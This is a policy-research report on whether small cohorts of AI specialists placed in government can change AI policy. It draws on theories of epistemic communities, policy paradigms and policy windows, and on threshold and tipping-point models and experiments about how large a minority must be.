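# Can a small group of trained experts inside government change AI policy?

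## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments hire specialists for work that generalist officials cannot do alone. Occasionally, a small group with the same training has taken posts in one government at about the same time, and policy in their field has changed course. The usual example is the economists from the University of Chicago's graduate programme who joined the Chilean government in the 1970s. Other groups with equally good credentials have changed little, and political scientists have long asked what explains the difference. The question now also matters in practice because governments, foundations, nonprofits and companies pay to put AI specialists into public posts, hoping the state will handle frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) better as a result.

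The case for paying for AI experts in government starts from a shortage of expertise. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes congressional staff who come to him because their boss wants to do something about AI and has given them no other direction. The executive branch seems little better off. A Brookings Institution fellow, writing in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, counted more than 56,000 technical job listings from US agencies since 2016, of which fewer than 3% explicitly asked for AI skills. The share rose to roughly 8% by 2024, but staff cuts early in the second Trump administration may have interrupted the rise. Existing posts can also stay empty. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions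 by February 2026, according to congressional audit findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

These numbers are proxies, because job listings record what agencies ask for, not what their officials know. An analyst who builds statistical models for a tax office may be no better placed than a lawyer to judge a frontier model. Willing applicants do not seem scarce, though. The head of the NobleReach Foundation, which places young technologists in public service, says in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* that 250 people applied for the 20 places in its first cohort, 1,300 applied for the second cohort and 3,000 for the third.

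An official who cannot judge a claim about AI has to ask someone who can, and that person often works for a company with money at stake. Transformer reports that Congress gets this expertise from company briefings. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* argues that such dependence makes capture more likely. Capture means the bending of a public body's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates or those who fund its staff. Specialists on the public payroll are meant to prevent this, but they can be open to capture too. *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, announced that the British government had taken $1 million from Meta for a group of AI fellows, though these fellows build tools for public services and do not write rules for AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked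 nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Washington, because of its ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members think AI could be catastrophic. Critics and supporters of these programmes both assume that the placements work.

### What counts as an insider cohort

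An insider cohort is a group of people with shared training who hold government posts at the same time and know of one another. The definition deliberately leaves out beliefs, so whether members agree on a programme has to be investigated separately. A neighbouring concept, the epistemic community, is a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of valid knowledge and a policy aim. Christensen (2020), in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, points out that researchers find it very hard to identify the boundaries of such a community because they rarely have detailed evidence of what its members believe. Training and government posts are easier to trace because they leave records.

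Lobbyists fall outside the definition. They may have expertise and money (Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer), but they cannot draft the minister's options or stay in the meeting after visitors leave. The distinction can blur, because outsiders can also gain real access to officials. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises outsiders to answer officials' small questions patiently until the officials start phoning them about large ones. An outsider who gains access this way loses it when the official changes jobs.

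Advisory committees are outside too. Canada has an AI expert group of about a dozen that reports regularly to policymakers. Its members can make recommendations, but others decide what to do with them. A single well-placed adviser can evidently do a great deal. Dean Ball spent a few months in the White House and was, according to the interview series Statecraft, the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But a single adviser has no colleagues with the same training to take over the work or support the same argument in another department. A cohort is worth studying separately because its members can do both for each other.

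Fellowship classes only partly fit the definition. Horizon's notice in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists placements at the Commerce and State Departments and on congressional committees, but also at think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment. Fellows at Carnegie work outside government, so they are not insiders even if they know fellows at Commerce well.

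It may also be wrong to assume that being inside government is what counts. According to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Recourse to Scientific Knowledge*, people used to think that an adviser's location determined both the advice and its influence. Companies, NGOs and academics now produce knowledge for decision-makers alongside officials, and these groups do different kinds of analysis and give different kinds of advice.

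### Three sizes of policy change

"Shifting policy" is too loose a phrase to test. The political scientist Peter Hall offers more precise terms in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), where he splits any policy into its goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. In his example of support for old people, the goal is to relieve their money problems, the instrument is a state pension, and the setting is the amount it pays.

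First-order change alters only the setting. Suppose the law requires AI developers to report any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Moving that threshold up or down is a first-order change, because the duty to report and the reason for it stay the same.

In second-order change, a government keeps its goal but adopts a new instrument to pursue it. An example is a government that already wants safe AI and founds a body to test models, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States did with the testing centre in its Commerce Department. Canada's December 2026 proposal for a "global technology stability board" would also be a second-order change. The board would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. In Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*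 (2026), the minister calls the need urgent but does not say whether the board will exist.

Third-order change replaces the goals of policy, and with them the framework in which officials think. Hall calls that framework a policy paradigm, meaning the shared ideas that specify what policy is for, which tools are available and what the problem is. Much of its influence comes from officials taking it for granted. A government that had aimed for rapid AI progress, with safety as a limit on it, would make a third-order change if it instead aimed to pace development so that capabilities advanced no faster than the means of checking them. Thresholds and testing bodies might survive, but they would serve a different purpose.

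The categories in this scheme can overlap. Raising a reporting threshold so high that no company ever reaches it is formally a change of setting, but in practice it ends the duty to report. The scheme still matters here because the answer to the question depends on the size of the change. Hall found that in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, officials drove the changes of setting and instrument, mostly out of public view, while politicians and the press drove the change of goals. He had picked a technical field in a country with a closed civil service, where official experts should have the most power, and even there they did not lead the change of goals. The smaller changes did not add up to a change of goals either. If the same holds for AI, a cohort could adjust thresholds for a decade without changing the aim of policy. However, Hall studied only one field in one country,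 and some later cases fit his findings poorly.

A shift is also not necessarily an improvement, since a cohort may succeed completely in changing policy and still be mistaken. Hall wrote in a footnote to his account of policy learning, reproduced on Marc Hudson's web page *Social Learning*, that governments can learn the wrong lesson from experience, much as a child can pick up bad habits.

### What the researchers do, and what their employers can decide

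An AI safety researcher studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The vacancies at Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026 give a fair idea of the work. The institute's teams study cyberattacks, autonomous systems, chemical and biological risks, AI's influence over people, and alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intended. A red team attacks models' safeguards to find out where they fail. Another opening covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and involves developing controls on them and forensics to establish what an agent did. Most of this is laboratory work, in which researchers design tests, run them and interpret the results. It gives them little practice in drafting a bill or getting the finance ministry to approve a policy paper, and a researcher who moves into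 government may need those skills more than the technical skills they were hired for.

How much the experts can change also depends on which institution they join. A ministry prepares legislation, bids for money and issues guidance, so a specialist there can shape the options that reach a minister. The minister chooses among them, and anything that needs a statute goes on to the legislature. A regulator applies powers that a statute has already granted, which may include writing detailed rules, demanding documents, investigating and imposing fines. It can often change a threshold if the legislature left the number open, but it cannot give itself a new purpose. A testing institute decides what to measure and how, and usually has some say over what it publishes. Unless the law gives the institute more power, the company decides whether to release a model.

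An institute can also lack secure legal authority and funding. Stanford lent Rob Reich to the US AI Safety Institute at no cost to the government. He recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so it ran on leftover money in the Commerce Department's budget with a very small staff. An institute is probably the most natural employer for a researcher, but also the one with the least power to compel anybody.

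### Why influence is hard to prove

Christensen borrows a definition of influence from the study of interest groups: "an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with her preferences." Applying it requires knowing what the experts wanted beforehand and what the government then decided. It also requires some idea of what the government would have decided without the experts, which is harder to establish.

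He describes three ways of doing this. Process-tracing follows a decision step by step, from the experts' initial preferences through their access to decision-makers, their attempts to persuade and the response they got, to the final text. It is thorough but works for only a handful of cases at a time. Researchers can also survey those involved about who had influence, but this measures reputation, and most respondents will have no first-hand knowledge of any particular decision. The third method is to score how closely decisions match what experts recommended. It works well for large numbers of cases, but a close match may be due to someone else who wanted the same thing.

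This difficulty has already arisen in AI policy. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes how Rishi Sunak's British government, which had favoured light regulation, changed its message on AI risk after he met the heads of leading AI companies in 2023. The centre concedes that nobody can measure the experts' influence, but then suggests that they prompted the change. They may have, but Sunak may also have held the meeting because his view was already changing.

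That second possibility is reverse causation, and it affects nearly every study of experts in government. Governments hire experts when they are already inclined to listen to them. *The Technical Competence of Economic Policy-Makers in Developed Democracies* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2013) examines 1,200 economic policymakers in EU and OECD democracies since 1973 and finds that governments appoint more technically competent ones during financial crises. Crises are also when economic policy changes most, whoever is in charge. *Commitment or expertise* (Alexiadou and Gunaydin, 2018) asks whether governments in a crisis choose technocrats for what they know or for their commitment to reform. In the latter case, the government appoints the expert because it has already decided to reform.

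A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose ten governments are receptive to AI safety and ten are not. Eight of the receptive governments and two of the others hire a cohort. Suppose also that the cohorts have no effect, and that receptive governments pass a safety measure 70% of the time and unreceptive ones 10% of the time. Among the ten governments with a cohort, the expected number of measures is 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.8. Among the ten without, it is 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.2. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that a cohort more than doubles the chance of passing a measure.

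Political receptivity, the readiness of those in power to adopt what experts propose, can change a lot within two years. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025. The Paris meeting was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A cohort of experts that arrived in 2023 would look effective for reasons that had little to do with its members, and the same people might look useless by 2025.

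The other standing problem is that successes are more likely to be recorded than failures. Henderson, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, observes that research on how policies spread between governments still concentrates on cases where a government adopted the policy. If every successful cohort in the literature had a shared doctrine and a patron in the cabinet, that would help explain their success only if the failed cohorts lacked them, and few people have checked. Programmes that place experts add to the imbalance. Horizon's notice reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government, but this figure doesn't show whether any policy changed. The record may also miss some successes, because an official who talks a minister out of a bad idea leaves no new law for a historian to find.

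Comparing similar cases with different outcomes helps show what makes expert groups succeed. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) compares groups of specialists who wanted governments to assess the costs and benefits of medical treatments before paying for them. In Poland, such a group formed around 2002, trained health ministry officials and gained influence inside the ministry. It then persuaded the minister that its method would solve two urgent problems, one of them compliance with an EU directive. A Czech group formed around 2011 and actively pursued the same goal, but did not get an institution to carry out the assessments. The Polish case alone would suggest that training officials and having contacts in the ministry are enough. Löblová instead emphasizes demand, because policymakers choose when, why and how they ask for expertise.

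No single kind of evidence solves all of these problems. Researchers can use theory to identify mechanisms to look for, but not to learn how often they occur. Mathematical models and small-group experiments can test whether a determined minority can sway a majority, and how large it must be, but the volunteers in those experiments don't have careers at stake or ministers to answer to. Only historical cases show how a cohort works over decades, but there are few of them, and most are famous because a notable change followed.

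Statistical studies compare many officials with different training, and are most convincing where something close to chance decided who got which official. Randomised trials deal with reverse causation by using a lottery to pick who receives the training or the evidence, but they usually test a course or a briefing, which is a much smaller thing than a cohort in post. The record of AI specialists in government since 2021 concerns the right people and subject, but it covers only a few years and offers no government without such specialists for comparison. Surveys and staffing data can't establish influence, though they can show whether AI safety researchers resemble the earlier cohorts in numbers, agreement, seniority and length of stay, and so how far the older cases apply to them.

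## Theories of how experts inside government change policy

The best-known theory of expert influence comes from international relations. In *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that governments facing a problem they do not understand turn to networks of specialists, the epistemic communities defined earlier, and that these specialists can shape what a government takes its own interests to be.

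### From uncertainty to office routine

Haas starts with officials who may have too little information about a situation, or too little general understanding to predict what each course of action would do. In one of his examples, the ozone layer, no minister could see the damage, and years of bargaining with other governments would not have taught anyone whether banning a chemical was worth the cost to industry. A minister in that position needs an interpretation, meaning an account of which processes are at work and what will probably follow from acting or waiting. Officials often don't notice how little they understand, and Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or shock to make them break their habits and seek help. Specialists sometimes cause the shock themselves when their findings reach the news.

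An epistemic community can then supply the interpretation. Haas defines it as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose members can also claim authority over the knowledge that policy requires. Löblová, who compared Polish and Czech specialists in health technology assessment, describes the four elements that specialists in this field share. Their value is that public budgets should cover only treatments that work, or that work well enough for their price. Their causal belief is that evidence-based decisions distribute health care resources better. Their tests of knowledge rest on the assumption that an analyst can measure, or at least rank, what a treatment is worth. Their policy aim is to get governments to use health technology assessment.

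Shared training does not by itself make a group of experts an epistemic community. Haas counts economists as a profession because they share methods but not aims, though a school within economics, such as the Keynesians, may form an epistemic community. A cohort of experts inside government may or may not be one. Two AI safety researchers from the same laboratory could agree that frontier AI is dangerous but disagree about whether a laboratory test predicts what a model will do after release. They would then give a minister conflicting advice on whether to license models on the basis of such tests.

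Haas also distinguishes these communities from interest groups. He argues that members would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, while an interest group would carry on. He mentions atmospheric scientists who kept to their scientific conclusions even though these went against their company's immediate economic needs. This standard is hard to meet, and outsiders will rarely be able to see whether a group meets it.

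Next, members take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and Haas expects the community's influence to grow as they gain power there. But large numbers alone do not seem to be enough. By his figures, the US government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983, yet studies of scientists' effect on American policy found only slight and passing influence. A post helps most when its holder can rule out some options as unworkable before the minister sees them. Few people need to hold such posts. Haas notes that the communities he and his colleagues studied were relatively small, although he gives no minimum size.

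In the last step, the specialists' beliefs become the office's routine. Organisations seldom reopen old choices unless a crisis forces them to. In the 1970s, Norway's oil ministry regulated safety on offshore rigs with the rules it already had for tankers. A cohort that writes the first rules in a new field may likewise settle cases it never considered. Haas expects experts to have the most effect when officials are regulating something for the first time and have no strong views about it.

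Experts may lose influence once governments accept their ideas. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recounts how experts on services such as banking and telecommunications persuaded governments to include services in world trade negotiations. Governments had not thought of services as trade and had seen the idea as risky. After they accepted it, the experts' influence declined.

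Haas's theory is cited more often than it is tested. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cited Haas's article and found that few of them identified a community by its four shared elements. Most used the term for any group of experts who give advice. But Haas had asked researchers to identify the members and their beliefs, trace what they did, look for other explanations, and compare governments where the community was active with those where it was not.

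### Authority, position and tools

Economists have a reputation for running policy, yet they often complain that politicians ignore them. In *Do economists make policies?* (2014), the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman suggest that both can be true, because a discipline affects policy through three channels and only some of them depend on anyone taking its advice.

One way experts can influence policy is through professional authority, the standing that gets them a hearing. In 1930 more than a thousand American economists signed a petition asking President Hoover to veto a large rise in tariffs. The petition was taken seriously because economists had signed it, but Hoover approved the tariffs anyway. This authority belongs to the discipline as a whole, so a cohort of experts has it from their first day in government but can lose it through the mistakes of colleagues elsewhere.

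A position inside government gives experts influence that doesn't depend on their reputation. Since Congress created the Council of Economic Advisers in 1946, American presidents have had economists whose job is to comment on proposals before a decision. An equally eminent economist at a university has to wait for an invitation. Even a junior official with no reputation can have influence, because whoever writes the first draft of a rule makes dozens of small choices that nobody above will revisit.

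The remaining channel is the set of tools and categories officials use to understand a problem. Hirschman and Berman include styles of reasoning, such as the economist's habit of looking for incentives and trade-offs, and devices such as cost-benefit analysis or the statistics that measure national output. For example, gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out most unpaid care at home. A finance ministry that judges its success by GDP will count the gain when a parent takes a paid job but not the loss of the care that parent stops providing, whatever its economists think about families.

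Tools like these can work even when politicians ignore advice, because they determine what information people have before they decide. Advice has to persuade someone each time a decision comes up, but people use a required form, statistic or test without ever having met its designers. Suppose a government rejects every economist's recommendation for a carbon tax but requires road planners to put a price on each tonne of carbon that a new road would add. Some roads will then look too expensive to build, even without the tax.

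The same could happen with AI. If a testing institute measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks but not how it influences its users, it will give ministers figures on the first but not the second. A legal threshold set in computing power would lead officials to examine large training runs and overlook small ones. In both cases the choice of measure could matter more than anything the researchers later write in a memo. The measure could also stay in use after the reason for it has gone, for instance if developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power but the law kept the same threshold. The influence experts have through choosing measures is especially hard to prove, because it isn't recorded in any decision.

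### Waiting for the moment

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a proposal that officials have ignored for a decade can suddenly become law. He drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and describes three largely separate processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps after a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists develop proposals, many of which are not yet linked to a problem. Political conditions change for other reasons, such as an election or a shift in the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Someone has to connect the three before the window closes, which may happen because the public loses interest, a key person leaves office, or nobody has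 a workable proposal.

Kingdon also found that presidents, their senior appointees and prominent members of Congress mostly determined which subjects got attention, while career officials, congressional staff and academics had much more say over which alternatives were available. This fits Hall's finding about who drove the change of goals in Britain. If it holds for AI, a cohort could design most of a government's response to an accident without having had any power to put the subject on the agenda.

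The economist Milton Friedman had made a similar point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. Only a crisis produces real change, he wrote, and what people do in one depends on the ideas that are "lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives available until politicians needed them. Haas would add that someone must bring those ideas to policymakers, since, as he wrote, "ideas would be sterile without carriers". A minister with three days to respond to a crisis is more likely to use an idea that an official in the next office can explain and defend than one that is only in a report on a think tank's website.

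Kingdon and Friedman both treat political receptivity as largely a matter of timing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a window for AI legislation has a one in ten chance of opening in any year, independently of other years. A specialist who stays in government for two years has a 19% chance of being there when one opens (1 − 0.9²). A team that keeps the post filled for ten years has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The gap helps explain why a programme of short placements could look useless for years even if its members were excellent, and why it matters whether each member hands the work to a successor.

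### Objections and replies

Alan Blinder served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Advice and Dissent* (2018), he concludes that politicians use economics to justify policies they already favor rather than to decide what to support. If he is right, the reverse causation described earlier is normal.

Haas had already conceded much of this. Politicians, he writes, may want expert advice to justify what they already plan, to excuse a delay, or to have someone to blame if the policy fails. But he thinks experts called in for these reasons may still move policy towards goals the politicians did not have in mind. This is plausible when a politician cares about the announcement and leaves the details to the experts. Hirschman and Berman's point about tools is another reply, because a politician who wants experts only for support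 still has to quote figures, and those figures use the experts' categories.

Neither reply helps much when experts disagree, because politicians can then choose which experts to rely on. Dunlop describes research on South Africa, where one group of AIDS experts faced a "counter-epistemic community" that understood the disease in a fundamentally different way and recommended radically different policies. Her own research found that the European Union and the United States justified different policies by relying on different expert groups, which interpreted the same evidence about growth hormones in contrasting ways. Politicians have a similar choice on AI, since respected researchers disagree about how dangerous frontier systems are.

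Mark Blyth's *Paradigms and Paradox* (2013) argues that Hall's account of how a policy paradigm falls combines two incompatible views of learning. In one, governments learn much as scientists are supposed to, revising their beliefs as policy failures accumulate. In the other, the paradigm itself determines what people count as a failure, so facts alone could never overturn it, and the outcome would depend on who has the authority to interpret them. Blyth also points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which the prevailing economic ideas survived despite a great deal of evidence against them.

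The two accounts conflict if both are meant to explain the same step, but they may explain different ones. A visible failure can discredit the people in charge without showing which rival is right, and politicians can then choose the replacement on other grounds. Blyth's point is still a problem for a cohort that expects events alone to change policy. Even if AI safety researchers correctly predicted an accident, ministers might blame it on one careless company and leave the aims of policy unchanged.

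Cross accepts most of Haas's framework but argues that epistemic communities vary in strength rather than being simply present or absent. She proposes that more cohesive communities have more influence. She makes professionalism their central attribute, so a community need not consist of scientists, and argues that experts and governments often strengthen each other. Researchers could test her hypothesis about cohesion by measuring how far members agree before anyone knows the result. They would have to compare several groups, and Cross complains that most studies in the field examine a single case. They would also have to rule out the possibility that influence produces cohesion, since experts whom a government already listens to have good reason to stay united.

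Löblová's comparison of Poland and the Czech Republic is harder for the theory to explain. In *Halted Diffusion* (Löblová, 2016), she argues that earlier work assumed decision makers follow an epistemic community's advice when they face a complex and uncertain problem. She used 77 interviews with people involved in health policy to study places where decision makers had not followed that advice. In both countries the specialists were organised, agreed on what they wanted and clearly influenced the debate, but only Poland set up an agency, in 2005. The Czech officials who first considered an agency favoured it, but a new minister arrived before it was set up.

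Löblová attributes the difference to demand from decision makers. When they see no need for expertise, she argues, the interests of everyone else, including the experts, are close to irrelevant. Czech insurers and medical device makers opposed an agency, but by her account their opposition was not decisive. Demand did not depend on good results either. She found almost no sound evaluation of whether these agencies improve health systems, and she suspects that ministers who welcomed the specialists mainly wanted to modernise.

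One objection is that experts can create some of the demand themselves, as the Polish group did by tying its method to problems the minister already had. Another is that the argument is circular if the only sign of demand is that the minister said yes, because "there was demand" then just restates the result. Löblová reduces this problem by asking officials in interviews what they wanted, though people remember a debate differently once they know how it ended. Two countries are too few to show how often a lack of demand stops experts, but they do show that agreement and organisation are not enough.

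### Six conditions for a cohort to shift policy

Together, these theories and objections suggest six things to look for in any insider cohort. The full list is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Condition | What has to be true | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | Members agree on aims, causes and evidence closely enough to give the same advice separately | Haas; Cross on cohesion |
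| Prepared programme | They have specific measures ready that a government could adopt at short notice | Kingdon; Friedman |
| Posts with authority | They draft the options, write the rules or take the decisions | Haas; Hirschman and Berman on position |
| Political sponsor | Someone with the power to act wants what they offer and will defend it | Löblová; the objections of Blinder and Blyth |
| Opening | A crisis, an election or a new problem makes existing policy hard to continue | Kingdon; Friedman; Haas on shocks |
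| Staying power | Members, their successors or their tools remain long enough to take effect and survive a change of minister | Haas on routine; Hirschman and Berman on tools |

Doctrine and programme are listed separately because a group can have one without the other. Researchers may agree completely that frontier AI is dangerous but have no draft bill. The sponsor and the opening are both parts of political receptivity, but a group may also have only one of them. A sympathetic minister may serve for years without a crisis, or a crisis may occur when the minister does not want to work with the experts.

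A sympathetic institution may also lack the power to act as a sponsor. Specialists in health technology assessment had European networks from the late 1980s, and Löblová describes the European Commission as being on their side. But member states wanted to keep control of health care, and the Commission could not make law without them. For years the specialists got temporary projects with precarious funding and a committee made up largely of ministry officials. The EU did not adopt a regulation on the subject until 2021.

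None of these theories requires all six conditions or specifies how much of one makes up for a lack of another. A tool that officials use every day might compensate for high staff turnover, and a powerful sponsor might get a badly prepared programme through. Money and training can help a cohort agree, draft its measures and keep its posts filled, but they do much less to produce a willing minister or a crisis at the right time. The Czech specialists fell short on these last two conditions, and a funder of AI placements has least control over them.

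## How many people it takes: threshold models and group experiments

Funders of AI placements can at least control how many people they place, but neither Haas's theory nor the six conditions specify how many are enough. Sociologists and physicists have studied the more general question of whether a group has a critical mass, a number or share of people beyond which a minority's view spreads to everyone else. The figures people often quote, 10%, 25% or 30%, all come from settings quite unlike a ministry.

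### How one person can stop a cascade

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. A person's threshold is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the risks. Thresholds can range from 0, for someone who will riot alone, to 99, for someone who will join only after everybody else has.

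Suppose the crowd has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, so the person at 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person at 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person at 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The person at 0 still breaks a window, but the two people at 2 see only one rioter, so they don't join, and neither does anyone else. The number of rioters falls from 100 to one, although the average threshold has risen by only 0.01.

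In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, but just above 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100.

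Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, even though the two crowds are almost identical. It is just as easy to misjudge officials' views from how their office acts. If a proposal for AI testing gets no support, the officials may oppose it, or many of them may be waiting for a few colleagues to go first.

Suppose five specialists will argue openly for a testing requirement regardless of what others do, but the next most willing official in the department won't join until there are ten supporters. No one joins the five. Hiring four more specialists like them wouldn't change that, but hiring a fifth would bring in that official, and much of the department might follow. A funder who evaluated the programme just before that last hire would probably cancel it. If a few officials had been willing to join with fewer supporters,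 the original five might have been enough.

Thresholds also depend on how secure people are and who their friends are. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, and officials on temporary contracts may be similarly cautious. In another example, a man will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 out of 100 people are rioting. He stays out if he gives everyone equal weight. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Specialists who have made friends around the office may therefore need fewer supporters than newcomers.

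These cascades are fragile partly because people in the model follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, presumably because someone occasionally acts early and fills a gap. In Granovetter's version, chance still affects who ends up in the crowd. He calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about 37% would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would have one such person but nobody ready to follow. Two departments that recruited from the same pool could therefore respond quite differently to equally good specialists.

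### Ten per cent in a model, 25 per cent in an experiment

The 10% figure comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which models people persuading each other in pairs. Everyone starts with opinion B except a committed group, whose members hold A and never change. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker states an opinion to a randomly chosen listener. A speaker who holds both opinions picks one at random. If the opinion is new to an uncommitted listener, the listener adds it and now holds both. If the listener already held it, both people keep only that opinion.

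In a large population, the tipping point is a committed group of just under 10%. The time needed to convert everyone grows exponentially with the population's size if the group is smaller than that, but only logarithmically if it is larger. The change comes with little warning, because just below the tipping point about 65% of the population still hold only the old opinion.

RPI, the researchers' university, publicised this result in very broad terms. In its *Minority Rules* (2011), Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, says that above 10% "the idea spreads like flame" and compares the process with the uprisings then under way in Tunisia and Egypt. Xie and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say the model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion or change it without deliberation. An official who has spent years defending a policy to parliament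 isn't in that situation.

The model also leaves out committed opponents. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups*, by Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues, adds them. If both sides have equal committed shares below about 16%, either opinion can dominate, and switching from one to the other takes exponentially long. Finance ministry staff whose job is to resist new spending might be such opponents.

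Other changes to the model can raise or lower the tipping point. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when some members of the minority are more committed than others. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller minority can tip the group when the uncommitted hold a wider range of opinions. This is consistent with Haas's expectation that experts have the most effect when officials have no settled view.

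Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 volunteers online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both players typed a name for it. If the names matched, each player earned 10 cents. Otherwise, both lost 10 cents. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

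Confederates of the researchers then began to type a different name and kept doing so. In the five groups where they made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the group adopted it. In one comparison, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in these groups was probably between the two.

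Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Their own model of the game shows one reason. Each uncommitted player remembers the last M names other people said and uses the most common. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analyse this model mathematically. Let r be the share of all statements that use the new name, and Φ(r) the probability that a player who hears it that often will say it. If the committed share is C, the group can stay divided only when

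r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r),

because committed players always say the new name and the rest say it with probability Φ(r). If players remember three names, Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³, and the equation has no solution with r below 1 once C exceeds 1/9. A committed minority of more than about 11% therefore wins in the end. If players remember 12 names, roughly what the volunteers' behaviour suggested, the same equation gives 24.2%. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a memory of 100 raises the threshold to 40%.

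Someone who remembers only three conversations can change after hearing the new name twice, while someone who remembers 100 must hear it in most of them. Ministries have precedents, files and long-serving staff, so if the comparison holds at all, they are probably nearer the upper end of this range. In the same simulations, a minority of less than 10% was also enough when everyone else liked the new convention twice as much as the old one. A few specialists may therefore make a lot of progress with a proposal that their colleagues already find attractive.

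### Shares, acts and actors

The 30% figure comes from research on women in organisations and parliaments, which is closer to government. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, Kanter (1977) drew on a study of a large American corporation to argue that the proportions of different kinds of people in a group shape how they treat each other. Where women made up 15% or less, they were tokens, whom the majority saw as representatives of their sex. Between 15% and 40%, they could form alliances and begin to influence the group's culture.

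Kanter thought two tokens were often too few to support each other, unless they identified strongly with their own group. Members of an insider cohort might identify this way, since they share training and know of one another. But her proportions concern people who are visibly different from their colleagues, and an AI specialist may not stand out in the same way. Tests of her theory have also had mixed results. *Tokens in the Tower*, a study of men and women in academic jobs, found that the proportions affected how similar people thought the members of each sex were to one another, but none of the other outcomes it measured.

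The political scientist Drude Dahlerup applied Kanter's ideas to Scandinavian parliaments in 1988 and concluded that no particular turning point could be identified. Many people nevertheless cite her article as the source of a 30% critical mass. In *Do Women Represent Women?* (2006), she describes how that figure spread. The United Nations endorsed a target of 30% women in decision-making positions, and 30% became the most common quota for candidates. Campaigners found it useful to claim that research supported a specific figure. Advocates of AI placements could easily make the same claim about 10% or 25%.

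Dahlerup proposed that researchers look instead for critical acts, meaning steps that improve a minority's position and lead to further changes. Her examples include recruiting more women and setting up equality institutions. For AI specialists, a comparable act might be creating a permanent testing team or changing a job description to require technical training of the next post-holder, either of which two people could do if they had the authority.

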